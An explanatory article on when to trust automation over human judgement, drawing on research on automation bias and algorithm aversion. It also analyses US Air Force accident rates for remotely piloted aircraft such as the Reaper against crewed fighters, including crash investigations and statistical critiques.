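# When to Trust a Machine over a Person: Remote Piloting and Other Safety-Critical Cases

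## What it means to trust a machine's advice over a person's judgement

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation examine when people rely on machines to judge, decide or act, and when they should. Automation is any machine that does a task a person would otherwise do, from a thermostat to an autopilot. The stakes are highest in flying, nuclear power and medicine, where machines now advise people, overrule them or act in their place. Remotely piloted aircraft, which a person on the ground flies through a data link, are a good test case because decades of flight records allow a comparison with crewed aircraft.

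Trusting a machine over a person means acting on the machine's output when the two conflict. Whether that is wise depends on how often each errs, what the person knows that the machine does not use, and the consequences of a mistake.

### Advice, authority and control

People hand decisions to machines to different degrees, and driving has an example of each. A navigation app gives advice by displaying a route, but the driver may take another. A traffic light has authority. The driver still works the pedals, but the law requires a stop at red, even at an empty crossing where stopping benefits no one. Automatic emergency braking has control because it applies the brakes itself when its sensors detect an obstacle too close ahead.

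An override is a person's decision to act against what the machine advises or does. Ignoring a navigation app delays the driver by a few minutes at worst. Running a red light is an offence for which the driver is held responsible. Stopping an automatic brake may be impossible, or may require the driver to react correctly within a second or two. Designers and regulators choose how much control to give a machine, and they may give a crude system full control while limiting a very accurate one to advice.

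Most of the automation that regulators have certified for aircraft and reactors follows rules written by engineers, which specify what the system does when a measurement passes a set limit. Artificial intelligence (AI), as the term is used here, means a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. An engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do in a given condition. With a trained model, testers mostly have to run it on many cases and count the errors, and that count is a safe guide only to cases similar to the ones they tried.

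### When the machine and the person disagree

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether an engine is on fire. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 10%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Over 1,000 cases the average result is:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
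|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 882 | 98 |
| Machine wrong | 18 | 2 |

The machine and the person disagree in 116 of 1,000 cases, or 11.6%. The machine is right in 98 of these, about 84%, and wrong in the other 18. A person who knows only that they disagree with the machine should therefore follow its advice. In general, if wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it are equally harmful, the person should follow it unless what they know makes it more likely than not that the machine is wrong.

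Someone who follows the rule and always accepts the machine's answer makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Someone who breaks it by overriding the machine in a random half of their disagreements reverses 58 answers, which corrects 9 errors and introduces 49 new ones. This raises the total to 60 errors, and the error rate from 2% to 6%.

Overrides help only if they fix more errors than they introduce. The machine is right in 98 of the disagreements and wrong in 18, so the person must be more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times as likely to override when the machine is wrong as when it is right. This is difficult but possible. A person who overrides in 12 of the 18 cases and only 6 of the 98 reduces the errors from the 20 the machine makes alone to 14.

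Bayes' rule, the formula for updating odds on new evidence, gives the same figure. Before the person gives an opinion, the odds that the machine is right are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. A contrary opinion from someone who is right nine times in ten divides those odds by nine, which leaves 5.4 to 1. Overriding the machine is then justified only if further evidence is more than 5.4 times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

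Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because the person and the machine may read the same faulty sensor, or the person may copy the machine. If both are wrong in a share *c* of all cases, they disagree in 12% − 2*c* of cases, and the machine is right in (10% − *c*)/(12% − 2*c*) of the disagreements. With *c* at 1%, they disagree in 10% of cases and the machine is right in 90% of those. With *c* at 2%, the person shares every one of the machine's errors, so overriding the machine can only do harm. Agreement is also less reassuring when errors are shared, because a second opinion is useful to the extent that it is wrong in different cases. About one agreed answer in 440 is wrong if the errors are independent, compared with one in 46 if they are fully shared.

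How sure a person should be that the machine is wrong before overriding it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *L* be the harm from following the machine when it is wrong and *K* the harm from overriding it when it is right. Overriding does less expected harm when the probability that the machine is wrong exceeds *K*/(*K* + *L*), which is one half when the two harms are equal. Suppose that leaving a real engine fire alone is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. A pilot who doubts a fire alarm should ignore it only if the chance that it is false is above 100/101, about 99%. With no alarm, a pilot who suspects a fire should act if the chance of fire is above 1/101, about 1%.

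An overall error rate also doesn't show whether a machine's errors are misses or false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, explains that designers choose an alarm's threshold, and that a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. The rarer the danger, the more false alarms there are for each real case caught. If one case in 1,000 is a real fire and the machine is wrong 2% of the time whether or not there is a fire, then 100,000 cases produce 98 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 95% of the alarms are false. Given the harms compared above, the pilot should still shut the engine down, because 95% is below the 99% threshold for ignoring the alarm, unless another instrument first shows whether there is a fire.

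### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

All of this assumes that the machine errs less often than the person. The classic evidence that simple formulas often do comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In clinical prediction an expert thinks the facts over, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. About 20 comparisons existed by then, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one, according to a later count by Grove and Meehl in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

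Grove and Meehl's own review covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap of about 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Grove and Meehl also considered the natural compromise of using both methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the dean cannot both admit and reject the applicant and has to choose one forecast over the other.

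These studies of diagnoses and human behaviour show that expertise and extra information are not enough to make a person the better judge. None of them involves a pilot reacting to changing weather, so we cannot conclude from them that a machine flies better.

Meehl himself gave the strongest argument for keeping an override. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the 90%. The new fact is close to certain and almost decides the outcome, but the formula doesn't account for it because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it. In the terms used above, the broken leg is evidence far stronger than 5.4 to 1.

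A person can mistake almost anything for a "broken leg", a decisive fact outside the machine's inputs. A feeling that a case is special is weaker evidence than such a fact. If experts were good at telling the difference, their additional information should have helped them beat the formula in more than 8 of the 136 studies, although decisive facts may have been scarce in those studies. Either way, the argument justifies overriding the machine only on the basis of a specific fact it lacks, not general confidence in one's own judgement.

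### Relying too much and relying too little

In practice people depart from the rule in both directions. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. These include errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt although better information is available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to over-reliance on AI systems.

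The psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events when a computer aid fails to prompt them, and how often they follow its wrong prompts. In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, she describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks that included 100 events needing a response. Half the students had a computer aid that displayed prompts, and the experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges were always accurate. The aid displayed nothing on six events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other events the aid displayed a wrong prompt, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts.

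Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid's benefit on the many events it got right outweighed its harm on the twelve it got wrong. A student who only obeyed the prompts would have scored 88, so the human check added almost nothing, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Students missed events because the machine had missed them, which is how correlated errors arise in practice.

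Professional pilots have behaved in much the same way as students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported simulator trials in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them before the flights of five other signs of fire, and the pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

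The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, participants used application files to forecast how well business school students had done. Some saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some saw their own results, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38.

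People who had seen the model at work were less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model and a person make forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment this difference could have been chance. In the first experiment, seeing the model's modest errors lowered participants' confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The aversion persisted in a different task, forecasting airline passenger numbers, where the human error was nearly double the model's.

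Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They attribute much of the earlier evidence of mistrust to studies that concerned matters of taste, such as jokes and films, or whose participants had just watched an algorithm fail. Dietvorst (2020) reports in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts slightly. Greater acceptance is therefore a reason to offer an override, even though the adjustments may well make the forecasts less accurate.

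Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, sets out the idea. Trusting a machine beyond its capability leads to misuse. The review's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have served them well.

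Trust should match more than a machine's average reliability, because a machine may be excellent in one mode and poor in another. Lee and See therefore add that trust should be specific, changing with the function in use and with the moment. They also separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Skitka's students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Their estimates suggest they under-trusted the aid, yet they still relied on it when its prompts were wrong.

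Lee and See name three bases for trust in a machine: performance (its record), process (an understanding of how it works) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). If people don't understand how a machine works, even a long record is a weak guide to how it will perform once conditions change.

### The monitor who loses the skill to step in

A common arrangement is to let the machine run while a person watches it, ready to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is much harder than it sounds. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her central point is that skills decay without use. A once-expert operator who has since only monitored may now be a beginner, and will likely have to take over when something has already gone wrong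 and the work calls for more skill than usual.

People are poor at monitoring automated processes. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Someone who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date understanding of its state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no such time. Engineers installed the machine because it decides faster and on more variables than the operator can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

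The 10% error rate was for someone who was in practice. Years of monitoring may raise it, and each override would then need stronger evidence while the person became less able to find it. Bainbridge proposed regular periods of manual control or, failing that, simulator training. She observed that the most successful automation may require the most training, because it seldom needs a person to intervene. For failures that develop within seconds, she saw no use in a human takeover and said the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the plant.

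## Accident rates of remotely piloted and crewed military aircraft

The US Air Force had flown remotely piloted aircraft for more than two million hours by 2014, and its Safety Center counts their accidents using the same definitions it uses for fighters and transports. Two aircraft from the American company General Atomics flew most of those hours. The MQ-1 Predator, a small propeller aircraft with a piston engine, served from 1996 to 2018. The MQ-9 Reaper, in service since 2007, is more than four times as heavy, has a turboprop engine and carries missiles and guided bombs.

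A person still decides where each of the two aircraft goes and what it does, but works through a control link (the radio or satellite connection that carries commands up and data back) and leaves most of the steady flying to an autopilot. The accident record therefore measures the safety of this arrangement, not of a computer replacing the pilot.

### How a crew on the ground flies a Reaper

A pilot sits in a ground control station with a sensor operator, who works the cameras. Their screens show the view from a camera in the aircraft's nose, a map and instrument readings. The pilot can fly by hand, but for most of a flight the autopilot holds a height, heading and speed that the pilot has set.

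Two crews usually share each remotely piloted flight. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, describe a Predator mission over Afghanistan in March 2013 that followed the normal sequence. A launch and recovery crew at the airfield took off using a direct radio link, which works only while the aircraft is in the antenna's line of sight. About 25 minutes later, they handed the aircraft to a mission crew in Fargo, North Dakota, who flew it by satellite. At the end of a mission, the airfield crew takes the aircraft back and lands it.

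The second crew is needed because the satellite link delays control. The relay satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, so a command travels at least 72,000 km up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the picture showing its effect takes as long to come back. A pilot sees the result of a control movement half a second later at best, and video compression and ground relays typically stretch the delay to more than a second. This hardly matters in level flight at a safe height, but close to a runway, a pilot who sees no response may push the control further and then have to undo the excess. The direct link has almost no delay from distance.

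A remote pilot also cannot feel the aircraft's movement or the engine's vibration, or hear the air passing over the airframe. Student pilots in the United States have to show that they can recognise a stall by sight, sound and feel. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Only screens and audible alarms can warn a remote pilot of one.

A Reaper crashed in Nevada in June 2016, about two minutes after one crew handed it to another. It was flying at 8,500 feet, and the new crew didn't realise that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000 feet. As they worked through the handover checklist, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and sent a command that gives quick manual control but also switches off every autopilot mode and the automatic stall protection. The pilot then reduced power, went back to the checklist without lowering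 the nose enough, and missed the visible and audible stall warnings. The sensor operator recognised the stall and called it out, but the pilot only added power instead of following the recovery procedure, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground.

The autopilot had followed its settings. The pilot guessed wrong about why the aircraft was climbing and overrode the autopilot, the one system that might have prevented the stall. Air Force investigators blamed the pilot for putting the checklist first and for failing to notice and recover from the stall. A pilot on board could have made the same mistake about the climb, but would probably have felt the aircraft slowing.

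If the control link fails, nobody can fly the aircraft from the ground. Crews prepare for this by storing a route in the aircraft's computer and updating the route as the mission progresses. When no signal has arrived for a set time, the autopilot follows the stored route, typically to a holding area within reach of a ground antenna, and circles there until a crew regains contact or the fuel runs out. The autopilot follows fixed rules and nobody can override it during this time, so it will fly into a storm or a hillside if the stored route leads there.

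The routine also needs working electronics. On the 2013 flight from Afghanistan, a weather technician had advised the crew to leave the area by 10:00 because a front was approaching. At 09:45 a base that expected an attack asked for their help, and they agreed to stay no later than 10:30. They turned away at 10:28, entered cloud at 10:35 and lost the link at 10:39. Radar showed the Predator falling out of controlled flight. The investigators concluded that lightning had damaged its electrical circuits, and they found no human factor in the accident. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that a crew in no physical danger may be more willing to stay near a storm. That is plausible, but crews on board have also taken risks to protect soldiers under attack, and one crash is not enough to establish why this crew stayed.

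### Lifetime accident rates

The Air Force measures safety by Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. A Class A mishap is its gravest kind of accident: a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a set cost, now $2.5 million. The Safety Center publishes a table for each type of aircraft with its hours and mishaps in every fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Dividing all of a type's mishaps by all of its hours gives these lifetime rates:

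| Aircraft | Pilot's position | Engines | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator | Ground | 1 | 6.4 |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | Ground | 1 | 2.9 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Ground | 1 | 2.3 |
| F-16 | On board | 1 | 3.2 |
| F-15 | On board | 2 | 2.3 |
| A-10 | On board | 2 | 1.8 |

The Reaper's figure runs to 2021 and those of the three crewed aircraft to 2023. For the F-16, the "lifetime" rate in the Safety Center's table is different because it averages the yearly rates, which gives a year with few flights as much weight as a busy one. If an aircraft had 5 mishaps in 10,000 hours in its first year and 3 in 150,000 hours in its second, its yearly rates would be 50 and 2 per 100,000 hours, which average 26. Its true rate over the two years would be 8 mishaps in 160,000 hours, or 5 per 100,000.

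By this measure the Predator had twice the accident rate of the F-16, while the Reaper had a lower rate than the F-16 and matched the F-15. The two drones' rates differ more from each other than the Reaper's does from that of any crewed type, so aircraft design seems to matter more than where the pilot sits. The Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, has flown much less, with 206,974 hours by the end of fiscal 2017. At a rate of 2.9, that would mean only six mishaps.

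### The Reaper and the F-16 in the same years

Lifetime accident rates cover different periods for different aircraft. The F-16's rate includes the early 1980s, when the aircraft was new and crashed often, whereas all of the Reaper's flights took place after 2007. Comparing the two over the same years removes this problem but leaves very few accidents to count.

In fiscal 2013 the F-16 had 3.68 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours. The Reaper's rate at about that time was 1.93, roughly half as high, but the difference could be due to chance. Jaussi and Hoffmann's figures imply that the Reaper fleet had only about three Class A mishaps while its total rose from 337,500 to 506,250 hours, a point it passed in fiscal 2014. Three mishaps at a rate of 1.93 means about 155,000 hours. If accidents happen at random, the 95% interval for the true average behind a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8. For the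 Reaper that is a rate between 0.4 and 5.6, and the F-16's 3.68 is well inside that range. The F-16's own rate also varies a good deal from year to year, and had been 2.22 two years earlier.

A rate based on more flying hours is more reliable. Over its next 633,000 hours, up to about 2017, the Reaper fleet had about 19 Class A mishaps, or 3.0 per 100,000 hours. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.7, which includes both F-16 rates given above. The apparent advantage in 2013 was most likely luck, and these figures don't show that either aircraft was safer per hour.

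Air Force staff have sometimes claimed more than this. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an analyst at the Safety Center said the drones' mishap rate for fiscal 2011 was lower than the F-16's. The drones had 13 mishaps that year, or 3.8 per 100,000 hours, while the F-16's rate was 2.22. The F-16's lifetime rate is also below 3.8. He may have been thinking of the average of the F-16's yearly rates, which is higher because of its bad early years.

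Drones have a higher accident rate than crewed aircraft as a whole. Air Force Times (2024) reported 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours for uncrewed aircraft in fiscal 2023 and 1.18 for crewed ones. If the drones flew about 340,000 hours, as they did in 2011, their rate is based on ten mishaps and has a 95% interval of 1.4 to 5.4. The difference is therefore probably real, though a single year is weak evidence. The crewed figure includes transports such as the C-17, which have four engines and mostly fly routine flights, so the F-16 is a closer comparison for a single-engined drone used in combat.

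Accidents have since become rarer. In fiscal 2025, the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Preliminary figures for fiscal 2026 show 11 by late May, the lowest rate this decade. Both totals combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so the improvement may have come from either or both.

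### Comparing fleets of the same age

New types of aircraft crash more often than old ones because engineers are still finding faults and crews are still learning. Air Force Times (2018) described this pattern for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, whose accident rates were high at first, fell sharply as operators gained practice and then levelled out. An early comparison by Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) did not account for this pattern. They reported that the Air Force had lost Predators at a rate of 14.2 per 100,000 flight hours over five years, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10. The Predator's total flight hours rose from 17,476 to 140,735 in that period, while the A-10 had already flown 3.8 million hours at the start.

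Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore compared the Reaper with six crewed aircraft at equal fleet experience. From the Safety Center's yearly data, they calculated each type's cumulative mishap rate (all mishaps to date divided by all flight hours to date) at benchmarks from 100,000 to 1,139,063 hours, each 50% higher than the last. Where a benchmark fell between two years, they interpolated linearly between the yearly values.

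At 100,000 hours, the Reaper's cumulative rate was 11.5, compared with 15.2 for the F-16, 10.6 for the F-15 and 12.6 for the A-10. At the last benchmark, the Reaper's rate was 3.5, compared with 6.8 for the F-16 and 3.9 for both the F-15 and the A-10. The U-2, B-1 bomber and F-22 fighter had flown fewer hours, so those comparisons stop earlier. The Reaper's rate was mostly above the B-1's, below the U-2's and above the F-22's. Jaussi and Hoffmann used a chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of numbers differ, and found that only the difference from the F-16 was statistically significant.

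The chi-square test is the weak part of the study. It requires counts of events, but Jaussi and Hoffmann used rates, so the result depends on the unit they picked. Their comparison of the Reaper and F-15 gave a statistic of 3.56, far below the 12.59 needed for significance, but expressing the same records per million hours would raise it to 35.6. The benchmarks also overlap, since a mishap in the first 100,000 hours counts toward all seven. Jaussi and Hoffmann acknowledge that their use of the test is unusual and offer it as a description of the gaps, not as statistical proof.

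Turning the rates back into counts avoids the difficulty. Multiplying each cumulative rate by the hours at the last shared benchmark gives approximate totals:

| Compared with | Flight hours of each fleet | Reaper's Class A mishaps | Crewed aircraft's Class A mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 1,139,063 | 40 | 77 |
| F-15 | 1,139,063 | 40 | 45 |
| A-10 | 1,139,063 | 40 | 44 |
| U-2 | 506,250 | 21 | 31 |
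| B-1 | 506,250 | 21 | 22 |
| F-22 | 225,000 | 14 | 13 |

Two equally safe fleets would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 40 to 77 by chance. The other five differences could be due to chance. A sounder calculation therefore still supports the study's conclusion that, at the same stage of its life, the Reaper crashed about as often as most crewed combat aircraft and less often than the F-16.

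Comparing fleets at equal experience may favor the Reaper because it is newer. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 all reached a million hours in the mid-1980s. The Reaper's designers could draw on another quarter of a century of progress in engines, electronics and autopilots, as well as the lessons of the Predator, so one would expect it to have fewer accidents early in its service. Jaussi and Hoffmann reply that some of the crewed data is more recent, since the B-1 reached 506,250 hours in 2007 and the U-2 in 2009. But both had been flying for decades by then, so many of their accidents are old too. The F-22 is the best answer to the objection. It passed 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, a year after the Reaper, and the two fleets had almost the same number of mishaps, although this comparison includes the fewest accidents.

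### The claim that drones are safer than private flying

In 2014 the Air Force made a bolder comparison, between its drones and general aviation. *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, an article by Stanley for the service's public affairs office, put the combined accident rate of the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk at 3.23 per 100,000 hours. It put the rate for general aviation, defined as all non-commercial flights, at more than 12, citing the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. A former safety director said he would rather have the Air Force's drones flying over his house than private aircraft.

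The two figures cover different events. The Air Force's rate of 3.23 includes only Class A mishaps, for which the damage threshold was then $2 million. The civil figure includes any accident in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. A hard landing that does $100,000 of structural damage to a private aircraft is therefore included, but the same damage to a Predator would be a Class C mishap, which the Air Force's rate leaves out.

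A fair comparison would include only the civil accidents that meet the military definition. Since 3.23 is about 27% of 12, the drones were safer only if more than about 27% of private accidents involved a death, a permanent total disability or a wrecked aircraft. Stanley doesn't give that share, so his figures don't show whether the drones were safer.

Accident rates are also a poor guide to the danger to people in the houses below. Stanley quotes an officer who explains that drones over the United States keep to official training areas, whereas private aircraft fly many times more hours over much more of the country. A drone crash on an empty range endangers nobody but counts in full towards the accident rate.

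The article's comparison with fighters has a separate error. Stanley calls the Reaper's record generally comparable to "early" rates of 3.68 for the F-16 and 1.26 for the F-15, but those are the fighters' rates for fiscal 2013. When the fighters were new, at 100,000 hours, their cumulative rates were 15.2 and 10.6, and using those rates would have made the drones look better.

### What distorts the rates

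Measuring accidents per flight hour favours aircraft that stay up for a long time, because take-off and landing are riskier than cruising. A Reaper may circle at a steady height for most of a day, and one that crashed in August 2025 had been on a 19-hour mission. If all Reaper flights lasted that long and all F-16 flights lasted two hours, the lifetime rates would amount to one Class A mishap in about 2,300 Reaper flights and one in about 15,600 F-16 flights. The Reaper's rate would then be nearly seven times worse per flight, even though it is slightly better per hour. The hourly rate is more relevant to a job such as watching a road all day, and the rate per flight to carrying something from one place to another.

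Having only one engine puts the drones at a disadvantage. An F-15 that loses an engine can fly home on the other, but a Reaper has no second engine. Crewed single-engine aircraft have the same weakness, so it is not a result of remote control. It may also explain part of the F-16's higher accident rate compared with the F-15.

The Safety Center leaves out losses to enemy action, so shootdowns of a slow, vulnerable aircraft do not raise its accident rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 14 Air Force aircraft had been destroyed in 2026 by late May, partly because of the war in Iran, compared with 11 Class A mishaps in the preliminary accident figures. But combat also causes accidents that do count, as when the Predator crew in Afghanistan stayed to protect a base and ran into a thunderstorm.

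The cost threshold has also risen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents*, from the early 2000s, puts it at $1 million, but it was $2 million by 2018 and is now $2.5 million. An accident that did $1.5 million of damage would have counted under the first rule but not under the later ones. Inflation has the opposite effect, because it makes the same repair cost more. Expensive aircraft also reach any threshold with much less physical damage than cheaper ones. When an F-35 fighter's engine sucked in a flashlight, the damage came to about $4 million, enough for a Class A mishap although the aircraft survived.

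Class B, the next grade down, covered damage from $600,000 to $2.5 million and certain serious injuries in fiscal 2023. Crewed aircraft had 1.95 of these mishaps per 100,000 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had only 0.23. The combined rate for Class A and Class B was 3.13 for crewed aircraft and 3.14 for drones. The two groups therefore had serious accidents almost equally often, but drone accidents were far more likely to fall in the worst class. This is consistent with a single-engined aircraft that either returns undamaged or is lost. It may also reflect how cheaply minor damage to a drone can be repaired.

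A crewed aircraft can also have a Class A mishap because someone on board dies, which cannot happen in a drone. This lowers the drones' rate a little. Keeping crews out of danger is also the main benefit of remote piloting, but a count of mishaps hides it because a drone lost at sea counts the same as a crash that kills its crew. Drones can still kill people on the ground. In September 2023, the spinning propeller of a Reaper struck and killed Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, a 32-year-old test engineer, during a ground test. Having no crew on board also affects decisions. Air Force Times notes that people often see drones as more dispensable, and a service that can accept losing an aircraft has less reason to pay for a second engine or to call off a mission in doubtful weather.

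### Human error and mechanical failure

If pilots cause most accidents, handing more of the flying to machines looks attractive. Jaussi and Hoffmann collected four studies of how often people were at fault in drone accidents: Williams (2004), Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), and Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013).

| Study | Events examined | Years | Share involving people | What the share measures |
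|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 15 Predator Class A mishaps | 1999–2003 | 67% | Human factors |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 42 Air Force mishaps, 38 of them Predators | 1993–2003 | 79% | Human factors |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 54 Predator mishaps and 41 near misses | 1997–2005 | 51% | Crew failures |
| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 Predator and Reaper Class A mishaps | 2004–2012 | 42% | Human error |

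The shares differ partly because the studies counted different things. "Human factors" can include a commander's bad planning or a badly designed control station, while "crew failures" covers only the people flying. An accident can also have several causes, so in Williams's study the shares for people, aircraft and maintenance add up to more than 100%. Giese and colleagues found that operator error was the main cause in 59% of the accidents that involved human error, which is only a quarter of all the accidents they studied.

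Human error plays a part in a higher share of accidents in crewed aircraft than in remotely piloted ones. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety*, a 1996 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that human error contributed to 73% of serious military flight mishaps. Pilots were responsible for 75% of 952 accidents in American private flying in 2014. In both crewed aircraft and the remotely piloted Predator and Reaper, skill-based errors are the most common, followed by bad decisions and then errors of perception.

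Human error could be involved in a smaller share of drone accidents either because remote crews make fewer mistakes or because drones break more often. Accident rates help to separate the two explanations. Drones had 3.8 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, within the period that Giese and colleagues studied. If 42% involved human error, that makes about 1.6 with human error and 2.2 without. For crewed military aircraft in 1995, GAO's figures of 1.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours and 73% give about 1.1 with human error and 0.4 without. The comparison is rough because the definitions and years don't match, but it suggests that human error was somewhat more frequent in drones, and that the larger difference was in accidents that involved no error by the crew or anyone else.

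A mechanical failure brought down a Reaper worth $13.1 million in the Mediterranean on 16 December 2024, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025). The U.S. Air Force investigation found that a coupling had failed and disconnected the propeller from the engine. In the data logs, two electronic units showed different speeds that were both accurate, which can happen only if the propeller has detached from the engine. The manufacturer thought a retaining ring was the part most likely to have failed. According to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), such rings have a history of excessive wear, and this aircraft was about halfway to the 3,000 hours at which mechanics would have replaced the part. The investigators could not reach the wreck to confirm that the ring had failed.

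The second Reaper crashed in the Middle East region on 31 August 2025, while a crew in South Dakota was flying it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* values the loss at $23.6 million. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that a damaged wire had probably shut down the fuel system, and that the crew tried twice to restart the engine during the descent but could not have saved the aircraft. It was the aircraft's first flight after a complete engine change. Mechanical failures like this can begin with a maintenance error, so mechanical and human causes are not always easy to separate.

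Task & Purpose counted 12 non-combat Reaper losses in Air Force accident reports going back to 2021, some from mechanical failures and others from pilots' mistakes. In the two cases above, a better pilot or a better autopilot would have made no difference once the propeller had come loose or the fuel had stopped. A pilot on board would have had the same dead engine and been forced to glide to a landing or eject.

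## Drone landings flown by hand and by computer

The skill of the pilot or autopilot matters during landing. In the 2000s, trained US Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand from the ground, while the US Army was buying drones that landed themselves. Nobody was on board in either case, so the main difference at touchdown was whether a person or a computer flew the aircraft. In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, used this contrast to accuse the Air Force of losing aircraft needlessly.

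### Why landing from the ground is hard

Pilots landed an older Army drone, the twin-engined Hunter, by hand. An external pilot stood beside the runway and steered the aircraft by sight, using a control box like those that model aircraft hobbyists use. Moving the stick left sent the Hunter to the pilot's left when it was flying away, but to the pilot's right when it was coming in to land. The pilot therefore had to reverse every sideways correction during landing, when there was least time to undo a mistake.

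Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, examined 32 Hunter accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Human factors contributed to 15 of them. Seven of those 15 (47%), or 22% of all 32 accidents, involved landing errors by the external pilot. The Navy's Pioneer, another drone with an external pilot, had landing errors in a similar share of its accidents, 46 of 239 (19%).

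A Predator pilot in a ground control station never faces reversed controls, but sees only a 30-degree view from the nose camera. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the wing that landed Predators at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compared it to looking through a soda straw, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*. He added that a Predator is very light by the end of a mission, and that landing one in a strong crosswind is almost like flying a paper aeroplane.

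Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020), an Air Force training handbook, describes a pilot landing a Reaper drone at its maximum weight for the first time, and in a crosswind. The aircraft bounced seven times, with impacts of up to five times the force of gravity, until the nose gear failed and the left main gear sheared off. The investigators called this a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections are so late or so large that they make the swings worse. Crew members called for a go-around, which means climbing away to try again, but the pilot did not perform it properly.

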